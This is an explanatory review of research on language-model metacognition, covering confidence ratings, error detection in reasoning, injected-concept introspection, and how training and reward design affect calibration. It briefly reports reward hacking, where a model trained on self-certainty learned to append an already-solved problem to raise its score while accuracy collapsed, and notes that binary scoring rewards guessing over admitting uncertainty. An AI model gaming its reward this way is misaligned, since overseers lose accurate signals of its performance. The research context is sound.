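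Servajean and Servajean (2026), in *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI*, measured M-ratios for GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp (with its reasoning mode off) and Mistral Medium. The models judged the tone of sentences, whether a sentence came from speech or writing, and whether it was missing a "the". Every M-ratio was between 0.5 and 1, so the models' confidence ratings were useful but did not make full use of their evidence. GPT-5 was much better than the other models at detecting a missing "the", with more than twice their d′, but its M-ratio showed no clear advantage in judging its own answers.

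The same study also tested control by describing one of the two possible answers as high-risk in the prompt. All three models adjusted how readily they gave that answer, in the direction appropriate to the risk.

The M-ratio suits only tasks with two possible answers. Cacioli points out that open questions don't offer such a choice, and that treating the data as if they did produces M-ratios near 1 however well or badly the model monitors itself. An alternative is to calculate how much knowing the model's confidence reduces the uncertainty about whether its answer is right. For the four models in the trivia test, the reduction was between 15% and 30%.

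### Do models notice an error as they make it?

In *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor*, Theron (2026) tested whether models notice the moment their reasoning goes wrong, which a rating of a whole answer does not show. Four open models with 7 to 15 billion parameters solved school and competition mathematics problems step by step. After each step, the model gave one percentage for its confidence in that step and another for its confidence that everything so far was right.

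Each model tried each problem eight times, and Theron kept the problems that the model solved on some attempts but not others. Claude Opus 5.5 then located the first wrong step in each attempt, using the reference solution but without seeing the percentages. This left 2,017 attempts with an error. When tested on 100 solutions with known errors, Claude Opus 5.5 found the exact step in 85.

The models' confidence hardly changed when the errors occurred. On average, they gave the wrong step a confidence of at least 95%. Their confidence in the partial solution fell by ten points or more at 8.7% of Llama's errors and at no more than 1.6% of the other models' errors.

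Theron measured discrimination by comparing only steps with the same number, because later steps are more likely to follow an error. The step number alone separates sound from faulty reasoning with an AUROC of about 0.7, much better than the models' confidence did.

| | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B | Phi-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts containing an error | 489 | 701 | 761 | 66 |
| Average confidence in the wrong step | 95.3% | 97.6% | 99.3% | 99.9% |
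| AUROC of confidence in the solution so far | 0.537 | 0.561 | 0.525 | 0.500 |
| Right in the end after a wrong step marked 95% | 21.2% | 10.6% | 4.7% | 2.0% |
| Right in the end after a wrong step marked 10% | 27.5% | 20.8% | 8.4% | 24.5% |
| Right in the end after a sound step marked 95% | 92.6% | 81.8% | 69.7% | 93.8% |
| Right in the end after a sound step marked 10% | 89.1% | 68.8% | 62.1% | 75.7% |

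The models also reported nearly the same confidence in the whole solution as in the latest step, even though small risks of error add up over many steps.

The last four rows come from a second experiment, in which Theron cut solutions off after a chosen step, replaced the model's percentages with either 95% or 10%, and let the model continue. The 10% figures made every model recover more often after a wrong step, but after a sound step they also made every model abandon some reasoning that would have succeeded.

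Telling the models to re-examine their work whenever confidence fell below 50% increased recovery further, to 38% for Qwen and Phi-4. It also made Llama reconsider almost indiscriminately. When a low confidence value was inserted, Llama wrote words such as "wait" or "mistake" in 92% of its continuations, whether the previous step was right or wrong.

An outside monitor that inserts doubt therefore has to be right often enough to pay for the damage. With the instruction to re-examine, low numbers gained Llama 15.9 percentage points after wrong steps and cost it 22.8 after sound ones, so the monitor breaks even when

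22.8 / (15.9 + 22.8) = 59%

of the steps it flags are wrong. The corresponding figure was 21% for Phi-4 and 81% for Mistral.

These are small models without training in long reasoning traces, so the results may not apply to current frontier models. Phi-4, the largest, contributed only 66 errors. The experiment also doesn't show why stated confidence failed. The models may not have detected their errors, or they may have had an internal signal of error that their stated confidence didn't reflect.

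*Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) found that activations predict errors early in a reasoning trace, while the text shows no sign of them. But four attempts to improve the reasoning by intervening on these signals failed, and the paper concludes that the signals accompany errors without affecting what the model does next. A different intervention might still work.

Models may find errors more easily when they get feedback from their environment. The web and desktop agents in Duan and colleagues' study often corrected themselves, and they could see the results of their actions, whereas a model that writes a wrong line of algebra gets no error message.

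### Confidence without self-report

When a model reports low confidence, it may be detecting its own uncertainty, or it may have learned that people find this kind of question hard. In *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, Ackerman (2025) tried to distinguish these possibilities by adapting tests in which animals can decline a difficult trial.

In the Delegate Game, a model is first shown how a simulated teammate did on 50 questions. For each new question, it either answers or passes the question to the teammate, with the goal of maximising the team's score. It never has to state its confidence. Ackerman compared these decisions with the model's earlier answers to the same questions. The analysis controlled for visible signs of difficulty, such as topic and length, and where possible for the model's own estimate of how many educated people would know the answer.

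Across 17 models and model settings from 2024 and 2025, the models' decisions were weakly related to their internal confidence. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the link between these decisions and whether the earlier answer was right reached at most 0.3, while the link with how evenly the model had spread its probability over the answer options reached almost 0.5. The second measure is a fairer test of self-monitoring because a model can act only on the signal it has. Newer models tended to do better.

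Visible signs of a question's difficulty often predicted models' decisions to delegate as well as internal confidence did, but these signs sometimes misled the models. Several models were more likely to delegate questions that asked for a number, although they were better than average at those. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet used its judgement well enough for its team to outscore the better member alone, by 5.4 points on one set of questions and 8.6 on another.

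A model can do poorly in this game even if its self-monitoring signal is good. Some models, GPT-5 most of all, were reluctant to delegate even to a teammate who had made no mistakes, so GPT-5's monitoring may have been better than its decisions.

In Ackerman's other test, the Second Chance Game, a model is told that its earlier answer to a question was wrong and is asked for a different one, without being shown the earlier answer. A model that can predict what it would say can avoid repeating it. In a control version, the model is told only that its answer was lost. The best models changed their answers about half as much as they should have. For GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, the change could not be explained by random choice, by picking implausible options or by added noise. Different models did well in the two games, so predicting an answer may be a separate ability from judging whether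 it will be right.

### Injected concepts

A more direct test changes a model's internal state and checks whether its report changes too. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) asked a model about a word such as "bread", recorded its activations, and subtracted the average activations for other words. The difference is an activation pattern that represents the concept. Lindsey then added this pattern to the model's activations while asking the model whether it detected an injected thought and what the thought was about.

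At the best setting, Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the injected concept on about 20% of trials. A trial counted only if the model reported the injection before mentioning the concept, so it could not have worked out the answer by reading its own text. It gave no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection. Some of its failures were strange. After one injection of "ocean", the model said "The ocean remains calm and undisturbed" while denying that it had detected anything.

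In another experiment, Lindsey wrote an out-of-place word into the model's reply and asked whether the model had meant to say it. The model usually called the word an accident. But if Lindsey had injected the matching concept into its activations beforehand, the model tended to accept the word as intended. The text was the same in both cases, so the model must have drawn on its earlier activations.

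Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the main experiment on two large open models with 821 concepts. Depending on where they injected the concept, Qwen3-235B reported an injection on up to 54% of trials and Llama 3.1 405B on up to 32%. Neither named the right concept more than 14% of the time. Three quarters of Qwen's wrong guesses were "apple". Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models can tell that something is unusual but not what it is. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) supports this conclusion. It found that detecting an injection and naming the concept depend on largely separate mechanisms in the open model Gemma 3.

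Injection may also simply make a model more likely to say yes. At one of the settings where detection looked most genuine, injection led Qwen to claim 29% of the time that it felt as though it had hands. Qwen reported an injected thought more often than that, so a bias towards "yes" explains only part of the result. The bias may explain more in small models, since *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) reports that injection pushed small open models towards "yes" even on questions such as whether the Moon is made of green cheese.

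*A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) asked models which of ten positions in a text contained the injection, instead of asking yes-or-no questions. Three models with 4 to 12 billion parameters did better than the 10% expected from guessing. This shows some sensitivity to the injection, but not that the models represent their own states. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) argues that a model might react to an irregularity in its processing and then report it without representing the state as its own. Lindsey also says the experiments do not directly demonstrate such a representation.

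Language models can probably monitor only part of their own activity. Ji-An and colleagues (2025) showed models example sentences, each labelled with the strength of a particular activation pattern. The models could learn to report only some patterns in new sentences and to strengthen or weaken them on request, and they learned more easily when a pattern had a clear meaning. Ji-An and colleagues called this set of patterns a "metacognitive space", which Oh and Gobet describe as a compressed version of the model's full internal state.

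All these experiments alter a model artificially, and noticing an implanted thought about bread is very different from noticing a mistake in a proof. People who oversee AI systems can treat a model's self-reports as leads to check against other evidence.

### Where the signals fail

Errors that a model makes consistently are the hardest to catch, because repeated samples agree on the wrong answer. Examining the model's internal state may not help either. *Masked by Consensus* (2026) describes a 2025 finding that this state can look the same when a model recalls a false fact as when it recalls a true one. Liu and colleagues cite work showing that such confident errors occur across models and tasks, and that reasoning models can reinforce them while reflecting on their answers. Theron's experiment left out many errors of this kind, because it used only problems that a model sometimes solved.

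Signals also weaken when the subject changes. In Cacioli's test, token probabilities were least informative on science and technology questions for all four models. When the same models answered another set of general-knowledge questions, the share of uncertainty that their confidence removed fell by 28% to 59%. A threshold chosen on one set of questions may therefore not suit another, even if both look like ordinary trivia.

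Changes in wording can alter both a model's answer and its self-monitoring signal. In the Delegate Game, models that chose to answer a question gave a different answer from their earlier one nearly 30% of the time, although nothing relevant had changed. A confidence estimate made in one context may therefore describe an answer the model no longer gives. Models' reports about injected concepts are also sensitive to the prompt. In *Latent Introspection* (2026), adding a document that explained how a model might introspect lowered Llama-70B's accuracy from 75.2% to 37.9% but raised Qwen-32B's.

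Pressure from a user can override a model's justified confidence. Kumaran and colleagues (2025), whose work Ackerman discusses, found that models are reluctant to change an answer when they can see that they gave it, but give too much weight to advice that contradicts them. Models also abandoned sound work when Theron's inserted percentages signalled doubt without explaining it. A user who asks "are you sure?" may lead a model to correct a wrong answer or abandon a right one, and cannot tell which has happened from the model's reconsideration.

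### Two readings of the evidence

On the optimistic reading, models have a real signal of their own reliability but express and use it poorly. This explains why probes can predict success before a model has written anything, why confidence remains linked to delegation after controlling for visible difficulty, and why reasoning traces can look confident while the activations predict an error. It also suggests that self-monitoring could improve a lot without models becoming better at the tasks. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Gemma 3 could detect far more injected concepts than it normally reported. Suppressing its tendency to refuse requests raised its detection rate from 10.8% to 63.8%, while false alarms rose from 0% to 7.3%.

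Sceptics think that most apparent self-knowledge is knowledge about questions. A model that has learned which topics are hard can give useful ratings without examining its own reasoning. This explains why Claude's ratings varied between problems but hardly at all between attempts at the same problem, and why stated confidence did not reflect errors in Theron's study. *Masked by Consensus* cites further support from a 2025 finding that predictors trained on past patterns of answers from several models did about as well as probes fitted to one model. If models had much private knowledge of their own correctness, the fitted probes should have done clearly better.

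Comparing several attempts at the same problem can help show whether a model monitors its own reasoning or only recognises hard problems, because the difficulty is constant and only the reasoning varies. For stated confidence, the results so far favour the second explanation. Activations give more support to the first. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* found that they carried some signal about which of two answers to the same question was right. That result comes from one unusual model, and repeating the comparison on frontier reasoning models would be a much stronger test.

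## What training does to confidence signals

Some of the faults in models' self-monitoring probably come from training. In pretraining, a language model learns to predict ordinary text, which directly rewards accurate probabilities. Developers then train it on examples of good answers, on people's preferences between answers, and by reinforcement learning on problems with known solutions. These later stages usually don't directly reward accurate probabilities, and they can teach a model to guess or to overstate its confidence.

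### Why guessing pays

Most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or for "I don't know". Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) point out in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that declining to answer is never the best choice under this scoring. A model with a 30% chance of being right scores 0.3 points on average if it guesses and 0 if it declines. If a wrong answer scores −1 instead, the guess averages 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 points, so declining is better.

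Kalai and colleagues propose that each question state a confidence target t, with a penalty of t/(1 − t) for a wrong answer. If the model's chance of being right is p, then:

expected score of answering = p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

This is positive only when p is greater than t, so a model should answer when its confidence exceeds the target and otherwise decline.

| Confidence target | Penalty for a wrong answer | Expected score at 30% confidence | Expected score at 80% confidence |
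|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| 50% | 1 | −0.4 | 0.6 |
| 75% | 3 | −1.8 | 0.2 |
| 90% | 9 | −6.0 | −1.0 |

Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". On such tests, a model that always guesses will outscore an equally knowledgeable model that admits uncertainty. Reinforcement learning often uses the same scoring as its reward, so a lucky guess gets the same reward as a well-founded answer.

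This explains why models answer when they should decline, but it doesn't fully explain overconfidence. A model could guess and add that it is only 30% sure. But when the reward depends only on the answer, nothing in the training keeps the stated confidence accurate.

### How calibration changes after pretraining

During pretraining, the penalty for each token is its surprisal. Suppose a model gives 90% to one word and 10% to another in a context where the first follows 70% of the time and the second 30%. Its average penalty is 1.10 bits. If it changed its probabilities to 70% and 30%, the penalty would fall to 0.88 bits, so training pushes the model towards the true frequencies.

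A well-calibrated model can still make many errors. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, Kalai and colleagues expect a pretrained model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. It may give each possible date a suitably low probability, but it still writes one of them.

The later stages of training often make calibration worse. In OpenAI's 2023 results, GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and less so afterward. *Mapping from Meaning* (2025), which also tested an older model, found that the pretrained version of Llama 2 was well calibrated, while the chat version's answers depended more on how a question was worded.

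One proposed cause is "preference collapse", described in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026). If 60% of people prefer one answer and 40% another, a model trained to please them may learn to give the first answer every time. Its probabilities then no longer show that the second answer was a serious candidate. The conversational format may also contribute. According to *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026), models trained to follow instructions are more confident in an answer presented as their own than in the same answer presented as a user's.

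Reinforcement learning that rewards correct answers has a mixed effect on calibration. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B this way on questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. Expected calibration error fell from 0.53 to 0.37 on these questions, but rose from 0.40 to 0.46 on six other sets of questions.

The improvement on the training task came from higher accuracy and doesn't mean the model became better at monitoring itself. Its accuracy there rose from 40% to 63%, so its constant certainty was wrong less often. A model that always claims 100% confidence at 63% accuracy has a calibration error of exactly 0.37. Its AUROC of 0.50 also fits a model that gives nearly every answer the same confidence.

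### A score that rewards honest confidence

Developers can instead make confidence part of the reward. The Brier score penalises an answer by (q − outcome)², where q is the stated confidence and the outcome is 1 or 0. If the true chance of being right is p, the expected penalty is:

p × (1 − q)² + (1 − p) × q² = (q − p)² + p × (1 − p)

The last term does not depend on q, so the expected penalty is smallest when q = p. A model with a 30% chance of being right has an expected penalty of 0.21 if it states 30%, 0.30 if it states 0%, and 0.57 if it states 90%. A score with this property is called a proper scoring rule.

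Some sensible-looking penalties reward a model for misstating its confidence. *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (2026) suggests penalising the absolute difference between confidence and outcome, rather than its square. If a model has a 30% chance of being right, its expected penalty is then 0.42 for stating 30% but only 0.30 for stating 0%. Above 50%, stating 100% gives the lowest expected penalty. Training on this penalty would therefore push confidence to the extremes.

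The Brier score also has a flaw if it is the only reward. A model can avoid any penalty by giving an answer that is certainly wrong and stating 0% confidence. Damani and colleagues therefore add a point for a right answer:

reward = outcome − (q − outcome)²

Its expected value is p² − (q − p)². Stating the true probability makes the second term zero, leaving p², which is highest for the answer most likely to be right. An honest answer with a 30% chance of being right now scores 0.09 on average, while a deliberately wrong one scores 0.

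The logarithmic score is also proper, but it doesn't work in this combination because its penalties have no upper limit. An answer given with an honest confidence of 30% would earn 0.3 − 0.61 = −0.31, so a deliberately wrong answer would earn more. Damani and colleagues prove that the combination works with any bounded proper scoring rule, provided the point for being right carries enough weight.

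### Results inside and outside the training task

Damani and colleagues' model reasons about the question, answers it, analyses its uncertainty and then states a confidence. The researchers removed both relevant paragraphs from a third of the training questions and one of the two from another third, so the model often lacked the information it needed. The table compares this model with one trained only to answer correctly, with and without a separate classifier that rates its answers.

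| | Accuracy, training task | AUROC | Calibration error | Accuracy, other tasks | AUROC | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7% | 0.54 | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.54 | 0.40 |
| Right answers only | 63.0% | 0.50 | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Right answers only, plus classifier | 63.0% | 0.66 | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.58 | 0.24 |
| Right answers and Brier score | 62.1% | 0.69 | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.68 | 0.21 |

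The new reward greatly improved calibration with almost no loss of accuracy. On the other tasks, the AUROC barely changed but the calibration error rose from 0.03 to 0.21, so discrimination carried over better than calibration. On unfamiliar tasks, the model also sometimes gave high confidence to several answers that could not all be right.

Most of the improvement came from the reward, not the written analysis of uncertainty. Asking the ordinary model for the same analysis lowered its calibration error on the training task only from 0.37 to 0.34. The specially trained model had an error of 0.09 even without the analysis.

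When Damani and colleagues trained on mathematics, the new reward gave a calibration error of 0.10, compared with 0.26 for ordinary training. First training the model briefly on example analyses improved calibration further but lowered accuracy on other tasks from 50.9% to 43.8%, perhaps because the model lost some of what it had learned earlier.

### What calibration training teaches

A model that learns to predict its own accuracy might detect its errors, or it might learn which kinds of question it usually gets right. Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, tested this with ten open models on multiple-choice questions about science, medicine and arithmetic. The models estimated their accuracy first, then answered without a reasoning trace.

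For each question, the researchers measured accuracy as the probability the model gave to the right option. They measured consistency by how strongly the model favoured one option, whether or not it was right:

consistency = 1 − entropy of the answer probabilities / log(number of options)

Suppose a model gives one of four options 97% and the others 1% each. Its consistency is 0.88. The model's accuracy is 0.97 if the favoured option is right and 0.01 if it is wrong. A signal that follows consistency will be the same in both cases.

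Yax and colleagues trained the models, together with a probe on their activations, to predict accuracy. On topics left out of training, the correlation between predicted and actual accuracy averaged 0.73, compared with 0.04 for the confidence that the untrained models stated in words. Some of that gain may come from using a probe instead of a stated number.

The trained signal followed accuracy closely only on questions similar to the training questions. When Qwen3.5-9B was trained and tested on arithmetic, its confidence correlated at 0.99 with accuracy and 0.84 with consistency. On medical questions, the correlations were 0.81 with accuracy and 0.94 with consistency. The arithmetic test questions lay between the training categories in difficulty, while the medical ones came from specialities separate from those in training. The confidence of models trained on arithmetic also switched to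 following consistency when they were tested on science or medicine.

On medical questions, Qwen3.5-9B never predicted an accuracy below chance (25%), even though it reliably chose the wrong option on many of them. A controller that used this signal would therefore miss errors that a model makes confidently and consistently, as does a check for agreement among samples.

Yax and colleagues suggest that consistency carries over because a model can read it from its own state on any question. To predict accuracy more closely, the model has to learn from examples how well it does on a particular topic, much as an outside observer would. This fits the finding that consistency appeared early in training and accuracy later. It might also explain why Damani and colleagues' model was much better calibrated on its training task than elsewhere. But that model rated an answer after reasoning about it,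 so it could look for mistakes in a way that Yax and colleagues' models could not.

### Confidence training and shorter reasoning

Training a monitoring signal can also change control. In *Learning to Stop Without Learning to Stop*, Hosseini, Tigalappanavara and colleagues (2026) taught models to predict their confidence partway through a reasoning trace, without rewarding brevity. They first found that one model, Nemotron-Nano-8B, typically wrote another 1,766 tokens after its confidence in an intermediate answer reached 95%, although the extra reasoning brought little gain on average.

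The researchers measured a model's confidence at points where it wrote "Wait", using the token probabilities of an intermediate answer, as CoDE-Stop does. They then trained the model on 600 competition mathematics problems to state this confidence as a percentage. Only the percentage counted towards the training loss, so the model wasn't learning to imitate its earlier reasoning. In the tests, nobody asked the models for their confidence or interrupted them.

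Across five tests in mathematics, science and programming, average token use fell by 19% for Qwen3-4B and by 10% to 11% for three other models. Average accuracy changed by at most 1.1 percentage points, and the changes were not statistically significant. By comparison, the early-stopping method DEER halved Nemotron's token use but cut its average accuracy from 64.1% to 48.7%.

The researchers also trained two of the models to predict other quantities.

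| What the model learned to predict | Change in tokens, Gemma-4-E2B | Change in tokens, Nemotron-Nano-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Its confidence | −11.7% | −9.7% |
| Its position in the trace | −7.3% | +1.3% |
| Whether the intermediate answer was right | +5.9% | −2.9% |
| Confidence values shuffled between examples | −0.1% | +4.0% |

The most important comparison used shuffled values. Shuffling kept the numbers and the training procedure the same but broke the link between each number and the reasoning it described. The savings disappeared, so the models must have been responding to the confidence information and not just to extra training. This is some of the best evidence that better monitoring can change how a model controls its own reasoning.

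Hosseini and colleagues took the confidence values from each model's own token probabilities, not from answers marked right or wrong. So the training could make a model better at reporting and using a signal it already had, but it gave the model no new information about which of its confident answers were wrong.

### When confidence becomes the reward

Some researchers have gone further and rewarded models for being confident. This is attractive because it needs no marked answers. Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, used a measure called self-certainty. At each position in an answer it is:

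self-certainty = −(1/V) × Σ log(V × p)

V is the number of tokens in the model's vocabulary, and the sum runs over all their probabilities p. Self-certainty is zero when every token is equally likely, and rises as the model concentrates its probability on a few. The method averages self-certainty over the answer. The model writes seven answers to each problem, and training reinforces those with above-average self-certainty.

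The table shows the accuracy of Qwen2.5-3B after training on mathematics problems. The last column is a test of programming.

| Reward | MATH500 | GSM8K | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 54.4% | 67.3% | 9.3% |
| Right answers | 63.6% | 82.6% | 8.5% |
| Agreement with the most common answer | 63.6% | 82.0% | 8.6% |
| Self-certainty | 61.2% | 79.2% | 15.3% |

Self-certainty worked nearly as well as marked answers in mathematics and improved programming more. Some of the gains may come from learning to follow instructions. A smaller model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, initially wrote repetitive nonsense and solved 9% of the MATH500 problems, but solved 53% after this training. *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* (Prabhudesai et al., 2025) used a similar reward, the negative of the average token entropy.

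Zhao and colleagues also found that a model can learn to exploit the reward. When a fixed copy of the original model computed self-certainty, the model in training learned after about 100 steps to add an already solved problem to its answer. This raised its score, but its accuracy collapsed. They saw no exploitation of this kind when the scoring model was updated along with the one in training.

Results are worse with longer training. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) compared five rewards of this kind on a model with 1.7 billion parameters. At first, rewarding agreement with the most common answer matched or beat training on marked answers. Later, the reward kept rising while accuracy on competition mathematics fell. Changing the training settings delayed the decline in nearly every case but did not prevent it. Even the most stable combination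 of settings failed after about 1,000 steps.

The rewards failed in different ways. Rewarding the probability of the whole answer made answers too short, because each extra token lowers that probability. Rewarding low average entropy led to repetition, because repeated text is easy to predict. Self-certainty and agreement failed most slowly, which may explain why Zhao and colleagues saw no collapse in their shorter runs.

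### How a model becomes surer without becoming more accurate

He and colleagues explain these results as sharpening, in which the model puts more and more probability on the answers it already favoured. For a reward based on agreement, the best policy at each step satisfies:

new odds of the favoured answer = old odds × e^(1/β)

The constant β sets the penalty for moving away from the current model. Actual training moves only part of the way at each step. If each step doubles the odds of an answer that starts at 60%, its probability rises to 75%, then 86%, then 92%, whether the answer is right or wrong.

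Suppose a model faces ten problems and gives its favourite answer 60% of the time on each. The favourite is right on six problems, and on the other four the right answer appears the remaining 40% of the time. A single attempt is therefore right 52% of the time on average. If training makes the model give its favourite nearly always, its accuracy rises to about 60%, which a majority vote could have reached without training. Its confidence in its favourites was well calibrated at 60%, but it rises to nearly 100%, which leaves a calibration error of about 0.4. Its confidence is also still the same on all ten problems, so it doesn't show which answers are wrong.

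He and colleagues found this pattern when they trained a model on 25 problems, one at a time, with a reward for low entropy. In 22 cases the model kept its original answer, right or wrong, and became surer of it. In the other three, the answer changed, twice from wrong to right and once from right to wrong.

Sharpening alone would make accuracy level off, not fall, so the later decline probably also involves tricks such as repetition, and changes that spread from one problem to another. These spreading changes can also help. In one test, training on six problems where the rewarded answers were mostly wrong led the model to solve two other problems it had previously got wrong.

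*Post-Training Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning from Self-Feedback* (2025) reports an exception. It found that rewarding the gap in probability between the top two candidates for each token in the final answer improved calibration with no loss of accuracy. This reward was not among the five that He and colleagues tested, so it's unclear whether the improvement would last through longer training.

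### Comparing the remedies

Kalai and colleagues propose changing how tests are scored, which requires no new training method. A developer could ask the same questions with several confidence targets and check whether the model declines to answer more often as the penalty for wrong answers rises. But their argument is theoretical, and they did not train a model this way. A model also needs a reasonably accurate confidence signal to follow the targets.

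Calibration rewards have more experimental support, but researchers disagree about how to apply them. In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) show mathematically that changes that improve accuracy can conflict with those that improve calibration. This need not contradict Damani and colleagues' proof, which concerns the best possible outcome, not how training reaches it. Ma and colleagues' method separates the two objectives. In tests on mathematics and programming, it matched the accuracy of ordinary reinforcement learning and had the best calibration of the methods compared.

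Other methods change how the model expresses its confidence. If it nearly always states 90% or 95%, reinforcement learning has few other values to reward. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) first teaches the model to use a wider range, which improved calibration and discrimination across 16 benchmarks. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) replaces the stated number with a separate output that training can adjust directly, and reports better accuracy and calibration. *RL-ARC* (2026) keeps Damani and colleagues' combination of correctness and Brier score but also uses the confidence a model expresses in its reasoning.

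All these methods need marked answers. When none are available, rewarding confidence can still be useful in small amounts. A study by He and colleagues found that training on small sets of problems avoided the collapse, so this approach could adapt a model to a particular test or specialised subject.

For longer training, they recommend rewards from outside the model. A computer can test a program or check a formal proof, and the result does not depend on the model's confidence. In a preliminary experiment, a reward based on checking solutions kept improving the model without the collapse seen with confidence rewards. Such checks can expose confident, consistent errors that the model's own signals miss, but they exist for only some tasks, and not for settling a disputed medical diagnosis or the meaning of an ambiguous request.
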